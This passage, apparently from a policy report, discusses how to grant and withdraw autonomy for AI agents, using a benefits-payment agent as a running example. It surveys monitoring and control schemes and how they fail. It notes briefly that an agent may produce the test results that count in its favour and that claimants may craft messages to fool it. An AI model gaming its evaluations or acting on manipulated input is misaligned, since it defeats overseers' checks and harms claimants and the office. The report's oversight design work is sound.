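In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil start with what a system can do, which sets the highest level of autonomy it could be allowed. Reviewers then lower the level until the company accepts the risk, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions and who would answer for them. If even the lowest level is too risky, the company redesigns the system. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay at the lowest three of their five levels, where people either do the work themselves or supervise the agent.

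Ghanem gives a rule for assigning autonomy levels to individual actions. An action qualifies for full autonomy only if software can undo it quickly, the stakes are low, there is an independent way to check the result, and attackers cannot easily shape the inputs. Read strictly, the rule would never let the benefits agent pay anyone on its own, because the office may not recover the money, no software can confirm that a claimant is in need, and claimants write the messages that the agent acts on. Ghanem devised the rule for software security, and the office could make an exception for small sums. The person accountable for the agent should record the reasons for any exception.

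### Evidence that raises or lowers authority

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that earns autonomy one skill at a time. It first observes, then drafts in isolation, then acts with approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. After the observation stage, each promotion requires that people rarely correct the agent, that they correct it less often than three review periods earlier, and that a person authorise the change. Demotion is automatic when corrections become too frequent or the cases too unfamiliar.

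Taken literally, the improvement condition would hold back an agent that had made no errors from the start, since its error rate could not fall. The office would do better to require a low error rate. Weber and Taneja acknowledge the more serious problem that a low correction rate may mean reviewers have stopped looking, and they recommend periodic seeded checks to detect this. Their small pilot measured the quality of written outputs and did not test the promotion rules.

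An agent can also change after it has earned its authority. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that the user set two limits when granting permission: a ceiling on what the agent may ever do under that permission, and a list of changes the agent can undergo without losing it, such as an update to its memory. Any other change suspends the permission, even if the agent's next action would be harmless. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can be reduced freely but expanded only on specified evidence.

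Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent's changes cannot take its effects beyond the ceiling on what the user has allowed, provided that every protected action passes through a monitor that the agent cannot alter and that correctly bounds what each action can do. They argue that success on past tasks shows that an agent is competent but not that it can resist attack, and that the agent may itself produce the test results that count in its favour. Good performance may therefore give the agent access to more of what the user has already allowed, but must never raise the ceiling.

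An agent's surroundings can change while the agent stays the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. When markets become turbulent, the old results no longer apply, so the agent's authority should shrink until there is evidence for the new conditions. A flood that brings the benefits office hundreds of unusual claims would have the same effect. Shajari tested the idea only in simulated trading.

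*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes the remaining scheme, a runtime assurance contract, which is a set of conditions that software checks before each action an agent takes. The software checks whether the action is within bounds, whether the information is current and whether a qualified reviewer is available if the action needs one. If any answer is no or unknown, the agent may not act, however well it scores elsewhere, and must try again, hand over or stop. An approval lapses if the model, the rules or the information change before the action takes place.

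Zabolotnii objects to combining such conditions into one trust score because a good result on one can hide a failure on another. In one vendor's introductory example, software quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three risks reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's password scores only 0.38 if it shows no other sign of danger, so the software lets it through.

Zabolotnii compared the two approaches on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed changes to files. At the vendor's settings, the score allowed 56 of the 63 changes that it should have blocked, and the contract's conditions allowed none. But the score did as well as the contract when its threshold was low enough for any one warning to block a change. On 124 new cases, written by a model that had not seen the software, both approaches allowed 35 of 79 faulty changes. Some of these were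 outside what the checks were meant to catch, but strict conditions cannot block a fault if nobody has written a check for it.

The schemes give different answers on who may change an agent's authority and why:

| Scheme | What raises authority | What lowers it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Evidence that the agent stays within a higher certified level | A change to the agent or its setting | An outside certifier |
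| Zheng and colleagues | An assessment that finds the risk acceptable | An assessment that does not | The organisation's risk reviewers |
| Ghanem | Reversible actions and independent checks | Failure to meet the criteria | A named accountable person |
| Weber and Taneja | Few corrections, and fewer than before | Frequent corrections or unfamiliar cases | A person promotes, and software demotes |
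| Zhang and Zhang | Evidence specified in advance, up to the ceiling | An unlisted change suspends the permission | The user sets the terms, and a separate monitor applies them |
| Shajari | Evidence that fits present conditions | Evidence that has expired or no longer applies | The organisation sets the ceiling and policy, and software applies them |
| Zabolotnii | Every condition passes, for that action only | Any condition fails or is unknown | Accountable owners set the conditions, and software applies them |

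For the benefits office, the most useful combination is a fixed ceiling on the agent's autonomy, automatic demotion and a named person who authorises each promotion. The office still has to work out how much evidence a promotion requires.

### A thousand payments without an error

Suppose caseworkers carefully review 1,000 of the agent's proposed payments and find nothing wrong. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, and errors occur independently, the chance of 1,000 correct payments in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the error rate. (A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of error-free cases.)

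If about half of the agent's 200 daily requests lead to a payment, it makes 2,000 payments a month. At an error rate of 0.3%, an average of six payments a month would be wrong, totalling €1,200 if each is for the full €200. A bad month could have ten by chance. The true error rate may be much lower, since 0.3% is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the evidence.

The office can weigh that loss against the time that continued checking would take. If each review takes 12 minutes, reviewing all 2,000 payments would take 400 hours a month, while reviewing a random 200 would take 40. The 360 hours saved would be enough for 1,800 reviews of risky benefit claims. At the average rate assumed earlier for the routed queue, those reviews would remove about 85 more errors than they added. On these figures, ending full review of payments looks sensible.

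The office should choose the number of reviews beforehand. If it restarts the count after every error and waits for a run of 1,000 correct payments, even a worse agent will eventually produce one. The office does not have to insist on a perfect record. One error in 1,000 raises the upper bound to about 0.47%, or nine or ten wrong payments a month, which the office might still accept. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes longer, because it requires about 3,000 reviews without an error.

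### What breaks the inference

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 60%, a record of 1,000 apparently correct payments is consistent with an error rate of up to 0.5%, or ten wrong payments a month. If they catch 13.6%, as the testers did in Anthropic's trial of approval prompts, the error rate could be as high as 2.2%, or 44 wrong payments a month, worth €8,800. The office needs to measure its reviewers' detection rate before it relies on the payment record.

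An agent's past record also doesn't justify giving a new model version more autonomy, because the old version produced that record. The office could run the new version on the 1,000 reviewed requests without issuing payments, and have caseworkers examine every decision that changed. This would reveal many differences with little effort, but the office would still need a fresh sample of current requests. It should also ask the vendor to announce updates, because it may not otherwise know that the version has changed.

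Unfamiliar cases are a problem even when the model stays the same. If only 20 of the 1,000 payments went to people with no fixed address, and all 20 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for that group would still be about 14%. The office could let the agent pay other claimants without approval while caseworkers continue to approve payments to this group. One faulty data import could also affect hundreds of payments at once, as Michigan's faulty treatment of wages affected thousands of fraud findings. The formula does not account for this because it treats errors as independent.

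At a limit of €500, six wrong payments would cost €3,000 instead of €1,200. Larger requests may also involve more complicated circumstances and attract more fraud, so the office has no good reason to assume the error rate would stay the same. It should review a new sample before raising the limit.

Adversarial claimants are the most serious problem for this calculation. The bound applies to future requests that resemble past ones, but someone who finds a message that fools the agent will use it again and tell others. The relevant figure is then the most the policy allows the agent to lose. With a daily limit of €20,000, the agent could lose €400,000 over 20 working days, more than 300 times the €1,200 estimated from the error rate. A clean record is therefore not a reason to loosen the daily limit.

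The record also omits people the agent should have paid but didn't. An agent could avoid wrong payments by turning away every doubtful request, so reviewers should also sample requests that did not lead to a payment.

### Conditions for tightening the rules

The office should write its conditions for restoring checks before it removes them, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the agent. Tightening should happen automatically, and loosening should require a named person's decision. A possible set of conditions is:

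| What happens | Immediate response | What the office needs before loosening again |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or its tools change | Caseworkers approve every payment | A comparison on old requests and a clean sample of new ones |
| Reviewers confirm two wrong payments in a month's random sample of 200 | Caseworkers approve every payment | An explanation, a repair and a new sample |
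| Reviewers catch fewer than half of seeded faults | No further autonomy, and a second person checks the sample | A better detection rate and a recalculated error bound |
| An unfamiliar kind of request becomes common | Those requests go to caseworkers | Enough reviewed cases of that kind |
| Several claimants send suspiciously similar messages | The office cancels the agent's payment credential | A fraud investigation |
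| Nobody has reviewed the monthly sample on time | Caseworkers approve every payment | A completed review and enough staff for the next one |

The second condition would sometimes raise a false alarm. If 0.3% of payments were wrong and reviewers caught 60% of errors, they would find two or more errors in the sample about one month in 20. If the error rate rose to 2%, that would happen about seven months in ten. The office could detect problems faster with a larger sample, or by checking 50 payments each week instead of 200 at the end of the month.

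Tighter rules must also cover payments already waiting in a queue. Shajari numbers each version of an agent's authority. If an agent receives permission to trade under version 41, and version 42 then takes effect with smaller limits, the system rejects the order. The benefits office could likewise have the payment system check the current rules when it sends the money.

### Singapore's framework and existing law

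Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published detailed guidance on these questions, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026 and expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

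The framework follows the same order as the staged approach. Organisations should limit an agent's tools and access at the planning stage, test it, then introduce it gradually and monitor it. IMDA distinguishes what an agent may do from how freely it may decide, so the office could reduce either one separately. Like the Singapore Consensus, the framework favours human approval at important checkpoints over continuous oversight of every workflow. Organisations should also audit whether the approvals still work, for example by monitoring override rates and response times. The May version added advice on managing changes, because a small change can have a large effect in a complex system.

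Guidance alone will not restrain a company that prefers to ignore it. In *Chilling autonomy*, Cihon argues that policymakers can already use existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cyber crime to steer developers towards agents that allow appropriate human oversight. This would be faster than waiting for the EU AI Act's oversight duties, which do not apply yet. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes also has a reason to make sure a person can stop the agent.

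However, existing law may fit agents badly. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that consumer protection law assumes a human reads disclosures before buying, and that laws on delegation generally assume both parties are legally recognised actors. The policy institute interface suggests classifying agents by autonomy as a first step towards liability rules. Cihon's approach seems most promising where an identifiable organisation deploys the agent and someone suffers a clear loss. It would help less when the benefits agent wrongly turns away a claimant who never learns why.

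### Full autonomy and the cost of waiting

Feng and colleagues cite researchers who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Caution is reasonable because small errors can compound over many steps when nobody can intervene, and responsibility becomes harder to establish. An agent with more autonomy also gives attackers more ways in. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they see possible exceptions where the agent cannot affect the outside world, or where human intervention demonstrably makes the results worse.

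Ghanem describes one such contained setting, a 2025 competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Its rules prohibited human help, and the competing systems found 54 of the 63 software flaws the organisers had planted. If such work stays isolated, a ban on full autonomy would give up results like this for little gain in safety. The argument for a ban is much stronger for systems that act on people and cannot reverse their actions. Even at its most autonomous, the benefits agent should work within limits the office can change and use a credential the office can cancel.

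Organisations may also extend autonomy too slowly. Claimants in urgent need then have to wait for approval, and users who get too many approval prompts may remove the safeguards altogether, as some Claude Code users have done.

According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's usage figures, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people with at least 750. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. They may have replaced approval with monitoring. The difference could also be a side effect of approving less, because someone who is asked to approve each action can refuse it and has less need to interrupt.

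The longest stretches of uninterrupted agent work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that people allow models less freedom than they can handle. Anthropic cautions, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval was the default, so some users may simply have been adjusting the settings to their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with autonomy from the start, and longer runs do not show that agents made fewer errors.

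According to Blockchain News, Anthropic opposes rules that require human approval for every action because they would add friction without making agents safer. The experiments on approval prompts support part of that argument, since tired users approve nearly everything. But users who switch off all prompts let the agent act alone on everything, including kinds of actions they have never checked. Granting autonomy for one kind of action at a time can relieve them of routine prompts sooner. For example, after reviewing 300 file notes without finding an error, the benefits office could let the agent write notes alone while caseworkers continued to approve its payments.
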